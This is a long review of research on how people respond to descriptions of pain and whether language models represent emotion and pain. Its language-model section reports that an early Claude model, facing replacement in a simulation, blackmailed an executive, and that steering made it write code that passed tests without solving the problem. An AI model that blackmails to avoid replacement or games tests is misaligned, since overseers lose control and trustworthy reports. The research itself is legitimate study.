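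In the newest test, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a dummy pill in another. To remove the influence of beliefs about painkillers, they told participants that both pills were meant to improve the scanner's signal. They predicted that naltrexone would increase both pain and empathy, but participants on the drug rated their own shocks as less painful and found the other person's shocks less unpleasant to witness. Their ratings of the other person's pain did not change reliably.

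Braunstein and colleagues emphasise that people's own pain and their discomfort at someone else's moved in the same direction. A shared mechanism would produce this result, but so would a drug that dulls unpleasant feelings in general. The researchers argue against general dulling because ratings of the other person's pain stayed the same, but someone on such a drug might still recognise that a shock hurts another person. They also point out that the earlier placebo studies they build on all come from their own laboratory, and that other laboratories have not yet replicated them.

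### A painkiller and a page of stories

Rütgen's participants had another person in the room, and Hartmann's and Zhao's looked at pictures. The closest study with stories tested a real painkiller. Dominik Mischkowski and two colleagues gave 80 students a drink containing either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol, the drug in Tylenol) or no drug. An hour later the students read eight short scenarios, four about physical injuries and four about troubles such as rejection and bereavement. Ohio State University's *When you take acetaminophen, you don't feel others' pain as much* (2016) gives the examples of a knife cut down to the bone and the death of a father.

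The students who had taken the drug rated the characters' pain as less severe. They also reported less distress of their own, on items such as "uncomfortable" and "wanted to cringe". Their distress averaged 2.15 out of 5 for the physical injuries, compared with 2.75 in the other group, and 2.00 for the other troubles, compared with 2.45.

This is the best evidence that a painkiller can change what people feel in response to text alone. It also avoids one weakness of the placebo experiments, because the students hadn't just received a shock and so couldn't judge a character's pain by how much the same shock had hurt them. But the drug reduced distress at the father's death as well as at the knife cut, and an earlier study by one of the same researchers found that it also blunts joy. A drug that weakens feelings generally would have the same effect even if readers didn't share the character's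 pain.

Ritter's design would also work with stories. People could read about either Bill's injury or John's rejected proposal and then receive a shock. If reading about an injury engages the pain system in particular, the shock should hurt more after Bill's story, even if the two stories are equally sad.

### Shared pain, shared unpleasantness, or concern

**Shared pain**, the interpretation with the least support, would mean that readers feel a weak version of the character's pain, including its sensory side. The strongest evidence for it is that Zhou's pattern for seen pain also tracked painful heat, but that finding came from pictures rather than stories, and the Neurologic Pain Signature did not track pictured injuries. Activity in sensory areas mostly differs between one's own pain and other people's, and a placebo for one hand did not specifically affect empathy for pain in that hand.

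**Shared unpleasantness** has the most support. In the placebo experiments, reducing people's own pain made witnessing someone else's pain less unpleasant. Students who took acetaminophen before reading were also less distressed. However, "shared" may be the wrong word, because people who looked at the numb hand found the needle unpleasant even though the patient felt no pain. The unpleasantness can therefore be the observer's own reaction to an injury. By Singer's definition, a reader empathizes only if the feeling resembles the character's and is caused by it, so a reader who is simply revolted by the picket isn't empathizing.

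**Concern without sharing** would mean that the reader works out how badly Bill is hurt and feels sorry for him without sharing any of his pain. This fits well with Krishnan's finding that seeing another person's pain depends mainly on mentalizing areas, and with the finding of Bruneau and colleagues that readers' compassion did not follow activity in the insula. Concern alone probably doesn't explain every response, because students who read about a knife cut said that they wanted to cringe, and people don't usually cringe out of concern. But it may be most of what happens when readers feel sorry for Zack, whose illness has not yet caused him much physical pain.

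## What must a reader already have in order to respond?

Researchers cannot remove a reader's memories of being hurt to test whether Bill's story still has an effect. They can instead study the few people who have never felt pain, and the larger number with aphantasia, who cannot picture a scene they read about. If these people respond to the same material in the same way as other readers, the response doesn't require the ability they lack. If they don't, that ability may help produce it.

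The second inference is harder, because people who lack one ability may differ in other ways too. If people who cannot picture a shark sweat less when they read about one, they may just sweat less at everything. Showing them a photograph of a shark would help settle that. The first inference also has a limit. People with no sense of smell can enjoy food, but smell still adds a good deal to most people's enjoyment of it.

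### Frightening stories without pictures

Researchers usually identify aphantasia with a 16-item questionnaire on which people rate each image from 1 (no image at all) to 5 (as vivid as real seeing). *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024) describes a study in which 0.8% of people had the lowest possible score and 3.9% scored 32 or less, a common cut-off. Many people with aphantasia therefore see dim images rather than none.

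Lang's theory of imagery implies that stories should affect the body less in people with aphantasia, who have little or no mental imagery. Wicken, Keogh and Pearson tested this in 2021 on 22 people with aphantasia and 24 with ordinary imagery. The participants read frightening scenarios while the researchers recorded their skin conductance. Education Career's *Spooky result in aphantasia test* gives the examples of being chased by a shark, falling off a cliff and sitting in a plane that is about to crash. Skin conductance rose in the people with ordinary imagery and stayed flat in those with aphantasia. When the participants looked at frightening pictures instead, the groups no longer differed.

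Joel Pearson, the senior researcher, described the result as the strongest evidence yet that imagery "plays a key role in linking thoughts and emotions". The pictures make the result persuasive because they rule out the possibility that people with aphantasia are just calmer or have less active sweat glands.

But the emotion was fear, the danger was to the reader, and nobody in these scenarios was in pain. A reader who cannot picture the shark may stay calm because the threat never seems close, but closeness may matter less for feeling sorry about Bill's leg.

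### A Christmas bauble and an electric shock

A later experiment seems to contradict this one. In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) tested 30 people with aphantasia and 44 with ordinary imagery. Another 31 people with ordinary imagery stared at a bright white screen during the imagining stage, because bright light can disrupt mental pictures. The researchers had registered their plan in advance.

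Participants first looked at pictures of a Christmas bauble and a banana box. One picture always came with an electric shock to the forearm, at a strength the participant had found unpleasant but tolerable. After an hour's break, recorded voices described the objects, and participants had to imagine each one ten times, this time without shocks.

People with aphantasia still responded. On average, their skin conductance rose detectably in response to 6.7 of the ten descriptions of the shocked object and 5.9 of the ten descriptions of the harmless one. The averages for all participants were 7.4 and 6.2, and the groups did not differ significantly. In every group, responses to the shocked object were larger at first, but the difference faded as no shocks came.

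The two experiments can be reconciled. Participants who heard about the bauble had each received ten shocks with it earlier that day, so they only needed to know which object the voice meant. Few of the people who read about the shark can have met one in the water, so the text itself had to make the danger matter to them. Imagery may therefore be important when a reader knows a threat only from the text, and less important when experience has already tied a thing to a bodily reaction. The association account would predict the latter. A person with aphantasia who had once slipped on a fence might sweat at Bill's story, while another who had never climbed one might not.

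But this explanation came after the results, and the experiments differ in other ways. A voice describing a bauble for two or three seconds is not a story. Monzel and colleagues also scaled each response relative to that person's own responses, which makes it easy to compare the bauble with the box but harder to see whether one group responded less overall.

The bright screen did not imitate aphantasia very well. People who stared at it rated their mental images about as vivid as the controls rated theirs, although they reported following the instructions less closely.

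On a scale from 0 to 100, people with aphantasia rated their fear at 14 on average, people with ordinary imagery at 30, and people who stared at the screen at 26. People with aphantasia had a weaker bodily response in the 2021 study, but in the 2025 study they had an ordinary bodily response and reported less fear.

A lack of mental pictures doesn't explain the lower reports well, because the gap was about as wide in the first stage, when people saw real pictures and received real shocks. Monzel and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia may be less aware of their own arousal, much like people with alexithymia, who have difficulty recognising their feelings. If so, a lack of imagery may not be why people with aphantasia say a story moved them less.

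### Less sympathy for the characters

In the study closest to narrative empathy, *The role of visual imagery in story reading* (Speed, Eekhof and Mak, 2024), 47 people with aphantasia and 51 without it read an ordinary short story. Those with aphantasia were less absorbed in the story, less emotionally engaged with the characters and less sympathetic towards them.

The readers with aphantasia liked the story just as much, however. PsyPost's *New aphantasia research sheds light on the role of visual imagery* reports that they remembered it equally well. According to Radboud University's *Lack of visual imagery does not lead to less pleasure in reading*, they appreciated the plot and the style but cared less for descriptions of scenery and action. The two groups read about the same number of books a year, and several of those with aphantasia wrote fiction themselves.

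The equal liking counts against the idea that people with aphantasia give low ratings to everything, but they may still notice or report their own emotions less. Their expectations may also lower their ratings. Researchers often recruit through online aphantasia groups, as Speed and colleagues did for their 2025 experiment with word pairs. Members of these groups know they have aphantasia and may assume that stories affect them less.

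Two other findings support a real link between imagery and empathy. Jin and colleagues report that people with stronger imagery feel more empathy for people described in words but not for people shown in pictures. The fear experiment found the same pattern, but for fear rather than empathy. In *Mental imagery in aesthetic appreciation and the understanding of the self*, people who tend to form detailed images of objects scored higher on empathy and on being transported into fictional worlds, but not on perspective-taking. So imagery seems to go with sharing feelings and not with mentalizing, as one would expect if readers with aphantasia understand a character perfectly well but feel less.

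These links may come partly from the questionnaires. Some empathy scales include questions about getting caught up in the feelings of characters in novels, so a person with vivid imagery may score higher without caring more about other people. *Is it really empathy?* (Monzel, Keidel and Reuter, 2023) examines whether imagery biases people's reports of their own empathy.

In *Aphantasia modulates immersion experience but not eye fixation patterns during story reading*, a story's content had a similar influence on where people with and without aphantasia looked, but their experience of immersion differed.

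### Do people with aphantasia really lack imagery?

What these studies show depends on what aphantasia is, and Cavedon-Taylor, in *Aphantasia and Psychological Disorder*, finds that researchers disagree about this. Some think people with aphantasia have mental images but no conscious access to them. Others think they cannot produce images at will but may still have involuntary ones, and many people with aphantasia do report seeing things in dreams. Others think they have no imagery of any kind. The readers of the short story felt their remaining sympathy without help from imagery only if this last view is right.

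The evidence for hidden imagery is mixed. Speed and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with aphantasia listened to sounds such as a crowd of seagulls. The participants reported no images, but the researchers could tell the sounds apart better than chance from activity in the participants' primary visual cortex. The researchers could no longer do this when the participants tried to imagine what they were hearing.

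Another experiment points the other way. Participants read sentences about hand actions, such as "I have a hair on my arm, I pull it out" (translated from French). The researchers measured whether the readers' movement systems became more excitable, which they took as a sign of simulating the action. People with aphantasia showed no such change. Pulling out a hair hurts slightly, so this may be the closest anyone has come to testing whether readers with aphantasia simulate a painful act, but the researchers measured only the response to the movement, not to the pain.

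Aphantasia also often extends beyond vision. Jin and colleagues cite a large study in which 54% of people with visual aphantasia reported weak or absent imagery in every sense, and a single case of a person who could not imagine pain either. Such a reader could not imagine even a faint ache when reading about Bill's leg. Comparing these readers with those who lack only visual imagery would show whether a reader's response depends on picturing the fence or on imagining the feel of the picket, but the studies of fear and of story reading mostly put both kinds of reader in one group.

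Aphantasia does not seem to protect people from strong emotion either. Monzel and colleagues cite a survey in which people with aphantasia scored about the same overall as other people on symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They had fewer intrusive memories but reported more negative changes in their thinking and mood, so distress can evidently last without mental images.

### People who have never felt pain

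People with congenital insensitivity to pain have abnormal pain fibres and have felt little or no physical pain. If we can understand another's pain only by drawing on our own, as Adam Smith thought, they should find it very hard to respond to Bill.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested patients who cannot feel pain in two studies. The first, *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), used descriptions of painful situations, faces in pain, and video clips in which something painful happened but nobody could be seen or heard reacting. In the second, from 2009, 13 patients and 13 other people watched videos in a brain scanner. Jarrett (2009) describes the results in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*.

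| Material | Verbal? | What was preserved | What was reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of painful situations (2006) | Yes | Ratings of the pain | Nothing reported |
| Faces in pain (2006) | No | Readiness to see pain in the face | Little or nothing |
| Clips of injuries without a face or a cry (2006) | No | Some recognition of pain | Pain ratings and the viewer's own aversion |
| Clips of injuries and of painful faces (2009) | No | Activity in the insula and middle cingulate | The link between that activity and bodily arousal |

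Only the descriptions were verbal, and the patients' ratings of the pain in them matched other people's. The patients therefore knew what hurts and roughly how much, which they must have learned by watching and listening to other people. This counts against Barsalou's 1999 theory, which implies that somebody who has never been in pain has only a fragment of the concept. A defender can reply that a rating scale is a crude measure, because a person may know that a scald is worse than a pinprick and still have no idea what either feels like.

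The descriptions, however, tested mentalizing, not the patients' own feelings. Their own aversion was lower for the silent clips, but the 2006 study has no comparable finding for the descriptions. It is still unknown whether a story can upset these patients as much as it upsets other readers. Researchers could easily find out by asking patients to read Bill's story and say how they felt.

The same patients underrated pain in the clips, which is odd, since a person who knows that boiling water hurts should also know it when watching somebody spill a kettle. Perhaps most viewers wince at such a clip and use the wince to judge how bad the injury is, while the patients, who don't wince, can't. When people hear a description, they may all rely on general knowledge, so the patients are at no disadvantage. If so, a reader's first response to a written injury depends less on the body than a viewer's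 does.

Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy judged the pain in both faces and clips to be worse, but the other participants showed no such relationship. In the 2009 study, patients with higher empathy scores also had more activity in areas linked to mentalizing, such as the medial prefrontal cortex, when they watched the clips. Danziger and colleagues think that the patients compensated for a missing ability by thinking harder about the other person. That is plausible, but a correlation among 13 people is weak support for it.

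These patients had no pain of their own to re-use, yet their insula and middle cingulate responded when they saw others hurt, which matters for the argument about overlapping brain activity. Danziger and colleagues concluded that the activity may reflect how unpleasant and important the sight is, and pointed out that grief and exclusion engage the same regions. The patients may have drawn on those experiences instead of pain.

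A smaller study supports the same point about people's own injuries. Radiology Business' *The ‘pain matrix’ may only be peripherally related to pain* describes how Tim Salomons and colleagues scanned two people who cannot feel pain and four who can, while applying a painful stimulus to the back of the hand. The four rated the pain 3.2 out of 10 on average. The other two felt none, but their pain regions still responded. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference between the groups is weak evidence that they responded alike. But the two people who felt no pain are enough to show that activity in the "pain network" is not itself pain.

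The second study did find one difference. In the comparison group, people whose insula and middle cingulate responded more also showed more bodily arousal, but in the patients the two were unrelated. Jarrett takes this to mean that other viewers simulate the injury in a more embodied way. It also fits the association account, because the patients never had the chance to learn to connect the sight of a wound with their own racing heart.

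*The Anatomy of Suffering* emphasises the loss, citing people with the condition as showing "blunted responses" to others' pain. This fits the results for clips without a face or a cry, but it is a poor summary of the results for words and faces.

A pain rating can miss whether the rater is moved by the other person's pain. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* includes an interview with Paul, who has never felt pain and broke his own fingers as a child when his parents refused him a snack. He finds it hard to show empathy to someone in pain and says, "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself." Paul might well rate the pain in Bill's leg at 8 or 9, but he seems to mean that he would not be moved by it.

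### Readers who live with pain

If experiencing pain strengthens the response to words about it, people who are in pain most days should respond more than others. Ritter, Franz and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced Brain Responses to Pain-Related Words in Chronic Back Pain Patients*, scanned 13 people with long-term back pain, seven of whom had had it for more than five years, and 13 similar people without it. Both groups read German adjectives in sets of five and imagined a situation to go with each word. Some words concerned pain, and the rest were neutral, pleasant or unpleasant in some other way. The researchers matched the pain words with the other unpleasant words for how negative and arousing they were.

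Compared with the other unpleasant words, pain words produced a larger response in patients than in the comparison group in three areas towards the front of the brain, including part of the middle cingulate. The posterior insula also responded more in patients, but only when the researchers compared pain words with all the other words, including pleasant and neutral ones.

The patients' ratings don't suggest that the words moved them more. They rated pain words as no more unpleasant or relevant to pain than the comparison group did, and they rated every kind of word as less arousing. Ritter and colleagues suggest that the patients may have become used to such words.

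Patients who reported more pain at the time showed a smaller extra response to pain words in several brain regions, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The correlation was −0.83 in the right insula. The true correlation is probably weaker, because there were only 13 patients and the figure comes from searching the whole brain for the strongest relationships. If the pattern is real, the insula may already have been responding to the patients' back pain, or that pain may have dampened the response to the words.

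The patients also had mild pain, averaging 1.7 out of 10 on the day. They had to go without medication for 48 hours, which probably put off people with severe pain.

Even a stronger result would have been hard to apply to stories, because a patient asked to imagine a situation that fits the word "aching" will probably think of their own back. The combat veterans who reacted strongly to scripts of their own memories were also responding to their own experience. Such experience can strengthen a reader's response without strengthening empathy. A person with chronic pain who reads about Joe's broken ankle may feel more for Joe than other readers do, or may start thinking about their own next bad night, which would be personal distress.

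### What all these readers had in common

The strongest form of embodied simulation fits this evidence least well of the three accounts of how words produce feeling. People who have never been in pain can say how much a described injury hurts, and people with aphantasia can follow and enjoy a story. Appraisal easily explains both results. It is harder to reconcile with the flat skin conductance of the people who read about the shark, since they presumably understood that a shark is dangerous. Association can account for the bauble and for the patients whose arousal did not follow their brain activity. Perhaps imagery mostly makes what a reader knows feel closer and more intense, and having felt pain mostly adds a bodily reaction to the sight of an injury.

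Together, these results don't show that a reader can do without both imagery and pain, because each group may have relied on what the other lacked. Danziger's patients had no experience of pain to draw on, but presumably most of them could picture a scene, and they had known fear, grief and rejection. The people with aphantasia could not picture a fence, but they had seen fences, and they had fallen over and grazed their knees.

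Every participant also had a body that sweats, a heart that speeds up, and emotions. They had seen, touched and heard things for years before they could read. The patients whose ratings of described pain were normal had presumably learned the word "pain" from people who cried out, held an injured hand and warned them about the stove.

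## Do language models respond to descriptions of suffering?

A language model learns the word "pain" from other words, whereas patients who cannot feel pain can still learn about it by watching other people get hurt. Developers train the model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, and usually train it further to act as a helpful assistant.

Only some of the findings about human readers apply to language models. The experiments show that words alone can engage a reader's existing systems for feeling, which were built by having a body and a past. A reader frowns when the considerate Mark runs out of petrol partly because the reader has a frowning muscle and has been stranded before. The experiments don't show that text can build such systems, because every participant, even those with aphantasia or no sense of pain, had most of them before learning to read.

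The experiments also don't rule out that text could produce such responses. Patients who had never felt pain could still judge how much a described injury would hurt, and a system with even less experience might be able to as well. Whether it could have anything like a reader's feeling depends on what it can learn about feeling from text.

### The structure of feeling or only its vocabulary

Novels, letters and court reports name feelings, but they also describe what frightens people, what they do as a threat comes closer and how long they take to recover. To predict what a frightened character will do next, a model might develop an internal state that functions partly like fear. Threats would trigger this state however they were worded, and the state would affect what the model wrote and did. If so, a system can learn the structure of affect from text, whether or not it feels anything.

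Alternatively, a language model may learn only which words tend to go together. Words about hospitals and funerals often come before words of sympathy, so a model could answer a bereaved person kindly just by following that pattern. On the association account, a human reader's feeling comes from links between word meanings and the body. A model that had learned only word patterns would link words only to other words.

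A model could also fall between these two. It might represent fear as a concept, and recognise it in many wordings, without being in any state that works like fear, much as a person might rate Bill's pain at 8 without being upset.

Like many models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the subject of the best-known study of emotion in language models, was trained on images as well as text. If it responds to suffering in a human-like way, pictures of injured or crying people may have contributed. Most of the models in the main study of pain, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, process only text, so they are better evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

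### What a direction is

For each word, a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers. Several dozen layers of computation update this list in turn before the model predicts the next word. The list at a given layer is called the model's activation at that layer.

Suppose the list had only three numbers, and they averaged 2, 1, 5 over frightening texts and 2, 3, 1 over other texts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 0, −2, 4, which is a **direction** for fear. Researchers score a new text much as they score a brain scan against a weighted pattern. They multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. A text with the numbers 1, 0, 3 scores 12, and one with 4, 3, 1 scores −2, so the first is more like the frightening texts.

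Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding the direction to its activations while it is writing and seeing what changes. They can't do this with a reader in a scanner. If the output changes, the direction affects the model's behaviour and isn't just a by-product.

Reverse inference is still a problem, because a direction captures whatever distinguishes one set of texts from another. If most of the frightening texts are set at night, the direction for fear will partly represent darkness.

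### 171 emotions from short stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories in which a character feels that emotion. They then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting directions emotion vectors.

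The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great and that the Tylenol they just took has ended all their pain, then asks for help getting more. The dose is either a safe 1,000 milligrams or a life-threatening 8,000. Changing this digit makes no clear difference in the early layers, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector is more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the model replies. The vector can't be copying the user's mood, because the user is cheerful. This resembles the reader's pity for Zack while he happily plans his summer.

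The researchers also found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. If a text describes one person as calm and another as upset, the "calm" vector becomes active again when the calm person is next mentioned. The model has one set of vectors for the speaker's emotion and another for the other person's, and it uses the same sets for the user, the assistant and characters labelled only "Person 1" and "Person 2". This is good evidence of something like mentalizing, since the model's activity tracks who feels what.

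But no vector seems to record one person's mood continuously. The researchers looked for one by training a classifier on dialogues in which some characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, so the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the dialogues. They suggest that the language model may instead look back at earlier text whenever a character's mood becomes relevant.

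Emotional context carries over from one sentence to the next. In another test, a user says that their marriage has been either really hard or really good lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector's activation still differs between the two versions while the model processes the party description.

### Kind replies and concern

The clearest evidence that the vectors affect behavior comes from steering. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) recounts a simulation in which an AI assistant in an office learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time. Turning up the "desperate" vector and turning down the "calm" vector raised the rate to 72%, while steering in the opposite direction reduced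 it to zero.

Turning up the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The model's text showed no obvious sign of desperation, which is hard to explain if the vector contains only vocabulary.

In these experiments, the assistant itself was in trouble. To see how the model responds to someone else's trouble, Sofroniew and colleagues gave it messages from users, including one whose dog had died that morning and one who had received an eviction notice. The "sad" vector became active for the dead dog and the "desperate" vector for the eviction, although the users didn't name those emotions. The "loving" vector became active for all of these messages, including the happy ones.

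The model seems to prepare its own response to the user's situation rather than simply echo the user, and this response looks more like concern than shared feeling. In eight messages written so that a suitable reply would have a different tone from the message, the vectors at the end of the message were only weakly related to those just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). The vectors just before the reply predicted its emotional tone well (0.87).

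But concern means wanting things to be better for someone, and steering a model with the "loving" vector doesn't reliably produce replies that show this. One user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened and was now afraid to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that the flood was a coincidence and advised the user to talk to someone about the anxiety. With "loving" turned up, it called the paintings a profound gift. A concerned friend would not have encouraged the belief. The vector seems to represent a warm manner, which can occur with or without care for what happens to the other person.

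Researchers also use "empathy" to mean different things. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examines whether models' empathetic replies depend on internal representations of the user's emotions. It defines affective empathy as generating a response that suits another person's state. A model that writes a kind message to a grieving user meets this definition regardless of its internal state. Singer's definition requires an emotional state that resembles the other person's, and a kind reply is little evidence of such a state.

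### Whose pain does the pain direction follow?

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 language models with published weights. They wrote 200 sentences that each end with "I feel:". Half described pain, defined broadly to include physical injury, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and being forced to act against one's values. The other half described related things, such as fear without harm, anger, bad news and the feeling of sunlight on the skin. In every model, subtracting the average activation for the second half from the average for the first gave a pain direction. This direction was equally clear in models with and without extra training as an assistant, so it seems to come from learning to predict text.

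They then scored 420 short conversations. In some, the user attacked or pressured the model, for example by insulting it, repeatedly rejecting its work or threatening to shut it down. In others, the user was suffering, and the rest were neutral. The table gives the average scores, in standard deviations above or below the average for all 420 conversations.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
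|---|---|---|---|---|
| User harms the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| User is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |

Scores on the pain direction were higher than in neutral conversations when the model was the target of harm, and lower when the user was suffering. The lowest score, −1.43, was for users in physical pain, such as from a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone. Scores on the fear, sadness and negative-emotion directions were higher when the user was suffering than when the model was the target of harm. The models therefore seem to represent the user's situation as bad, even though the pain direction doesn't rise.

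That looks like concern without shared pain, but the method may explain much of it. The direction came from sentences ending in "I feel:", so it may partly reflect whether the next speaker is likely to report pain. The researchers read the activations at the point where the model was about to reply. When a user describes a kidney stone, the next speaker is the assistant, which has no body and is unlikely to report pain.

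In one test, Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant said every line and the user was about to reply. The results were almost the same (+0.46 for harm to the speaker about to reply and −0.52 for the other speaker's suffering). Introducing the next speaker as Marie Curie, a talking dog or a teapot also made little difference. These results fit a direction that follows the position of the next speaker, but the researchers say the results don't settle whether the direction represents the model, the assistant character or whoever speaks next.

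The conversations also differed in content, since the model received insults and the user suffered bereavement and broken bones. The researchers therefore rewrote some of the insults so that users insulted themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The pain score then rose only about half as far above its level in neutral conversations, so it depends on both the target of the insult and the wording.

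The very low score for physical pain may also come partly from vocabulary. When the researchers repeated the analysis with averages of word meanings instead of a language model, users in physical pain still ranked low, between 16th and 21st of the 21 kinds of conversation. The direction seems to have little to do with bodies, because when the researchers added it to a model's activations, the model wrote about being a failure, worthless or unloved and rarely mentioned physical sensations.

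The test closest to narrative presented each conversation as lines between two characters in a book that the user was writing. The difference between harm and suffering remained in all 25 models but shrank to about 22% of its previous size. Like most people reading a novel, the model was not being hurt or talking with anyone in pain. Bruneau and colleagues compared people's responses to stories about an injury and painless versions of the same stories. The researchers didn't make this comparison with models, but those stories would be a good test.

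### The same insult with three targets

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) retested whether the pain direction responds more strongly when the model is the target. It used 20 insults and threats, keeping the words the same whether they were directed at the assistant, about to be said to a coworker, or something the user's partner had said to the user. It measured how much each one raised the pain score above that of neutral requests presented in the same way.

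In the late layer that the original researchers used to build the direction, insults to the assistant raised the score well above neutral in all three models tested, but the same insults to a coworker or the user raised it further. When Ferrara rebuilt the direction separately at every layer, harm to the assistant scored clearly highest in 3 of 32 layers in a Llama model, 6 of 28 in a small Qwen model and 15 of 64 in a larger one, mostly in early or middle layers. In the last layer of every model, harm to somebody else scored higher.

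Whether a model's pain direction responds more to its own trouble or to another's depends on the part of the model examined. Ferrara's design is better for isolating the effect of the target because the insults are identical. The original study covers more models and many more situations, including physical pain, which is absent from Ferrara's 20 sentences. In both studies, the direction carries some information about whose pain a text describes. In Ferrara's test, sentences about pain in the first person scored about twice as high as the same sentences in the third person, relative to comparison sentences.

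A higher score for harm to a coworker contradicts the conclusion that the pain direction responds only to harm to the model. But it isn't evidence that the model shares the coworker's pain, because it could reflect recognition that an insult hurts, much as the people who rated Bill's pain recognised that a picket through the leg hurts.

### How far averages of words can go

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this evidence requires a language model. Barenholtz used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so "sharp" has the same list in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each sentence by averaging the lists for its words, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

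Even this crude method scored a randomly chosen pain sentence higher than a randomly chosen comparison sentence 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the language models and 50% for chance. It was much worse at telling pain from intensely exciting good experiences (66% to 71%).

Barenholtz also tested emotions in stories. Claude's stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used similar ones by another model, which had been told to convey one of 12 emotions without naming it or using a synonym. Averages of words picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% by guessing. A story that avoids the word "desperate" can still use related words. In the example that Claude's researchers gave, a man faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife, and the words for all of those events often appear near "desperate".

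Word embeddings, which learn only from text and are far simpler than any chatbot, grouped arrest, dismissal and divorce with desperation. Vocabulary therefore contains a lot of information about feeling, and reading an emotion from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model has learned anything beyond vocabulary.

Word averages can't explain everything. They barely change when an amount goes from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, and Barenholtz accepts that the method can't test such cases or the effects of steering. In the pain study, the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models, but ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 in four sets of word embeddings. These cases and the effects of steering are therefore better evidence that models learn some of the structure of feeling than the existence of a direction for pain or sadness.

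### A distressing story and then a questionnaire

Other researchers give a model a distressing text and measure its answers afterwards. Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 read accounts of traumatic events and then fill in a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure a person's current anxiety. Its anxiety scores rose, then fell partway back after it read relaxation exercises.

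*Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) measured models' moral judgement rather than their reported feelings. Several models answered moral questions on topics such as privacy, violence and deception before and after reading negative narratives. Their accuracy fell by an amount that depended on the kind of narrative. Models with stronger safety training generally remained fairly stable.

A person who has just read something horrifying may also report anxiety and judge badly, but these results could have a cause other than distress. A language model produces text that fits what came before. After a soldier's account of an ambush, the most fitting answer to "I am tense" is "very much so", because the soldier would say that. The questionnaire may then be measuring the narrator's anxiety, which the model has inferred from the text. The drop in moral accuracy could have a similar cause, since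 an answer that excuses lying may fit better after pages in which people lie and hurt each other.

In the main experiment, Ferrara added directions for pain, sadness, fear and other things to models while they carried out ordinary tasks, and then asked them what had changed. In a control condition, the models saw the text they had written under the influence of a direction, but the direction was no longer active. When the models could name what Ferrara had added, they could mostly do so just as often from the text alone. For example, Llama chose the right topic over an alternative in 88% to 97% of trials when the topic was the ocean or bread, but it did as well from the text alone, because it had written about those topics.

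In a further test, Ferrara kept the pain direction active at high strength while asking the questions. Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements about a neutral passage by someone else. The steering affected what the model wrote about emotion generally, with no additional effect on its reports about itself.

Self-reports can also miss information that is present in a model's activations. The largest model Ferrara tested named the added pain in none of 2,880 trials, yet a simple classifier could almost always tell from its activations whether the added direction was for pain or sadness. After training on 80 tasks, the same model correctly identified the added emotion on every new task. Sadness and fear did sometimes show up more in models' reports about themselves than in their judgements of the neutral passage.

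A distressing story might cause distress in a language model, but the same text also suggests distressed answers on a questionnaire, so researchers can't remove the possible cause and keep the text. They could instead ask the model to fill in the questionnaire for a stranger who hasn't read the story. If the stranger's distress scores also rose, the model would be continuing the text.

### Emotions or concepts of emotions?

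In a June 2026 critique of the Claude study, the emotion psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions have two functions. Emotions interpret a situation, for instance as a threat, and they reorganise how a person deals with it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude's activity partly serves to interpret situations. But they see no sign of reorganisation, because every step of the model's computation has the same fixed structure, and an emotion vector influences the next word just as any other feature of the text does. They conclude that the model has learned to represent concepts of emotions. They don't think a model would need a face, a racing heart or conscious feeling to have emotions.

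They also dispute that each emotion has one consistent vector, since in brain imaging studies the same emotion has produced different activity across people and situations. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the vectors are averages over 1,200 stories, and an average would look consistent even if individual cases varied widely. Pain may also differ from emotions in this respect, since a single pattern of brain activity tracked painful heat in everyone Krishnan and colleagues scanned.

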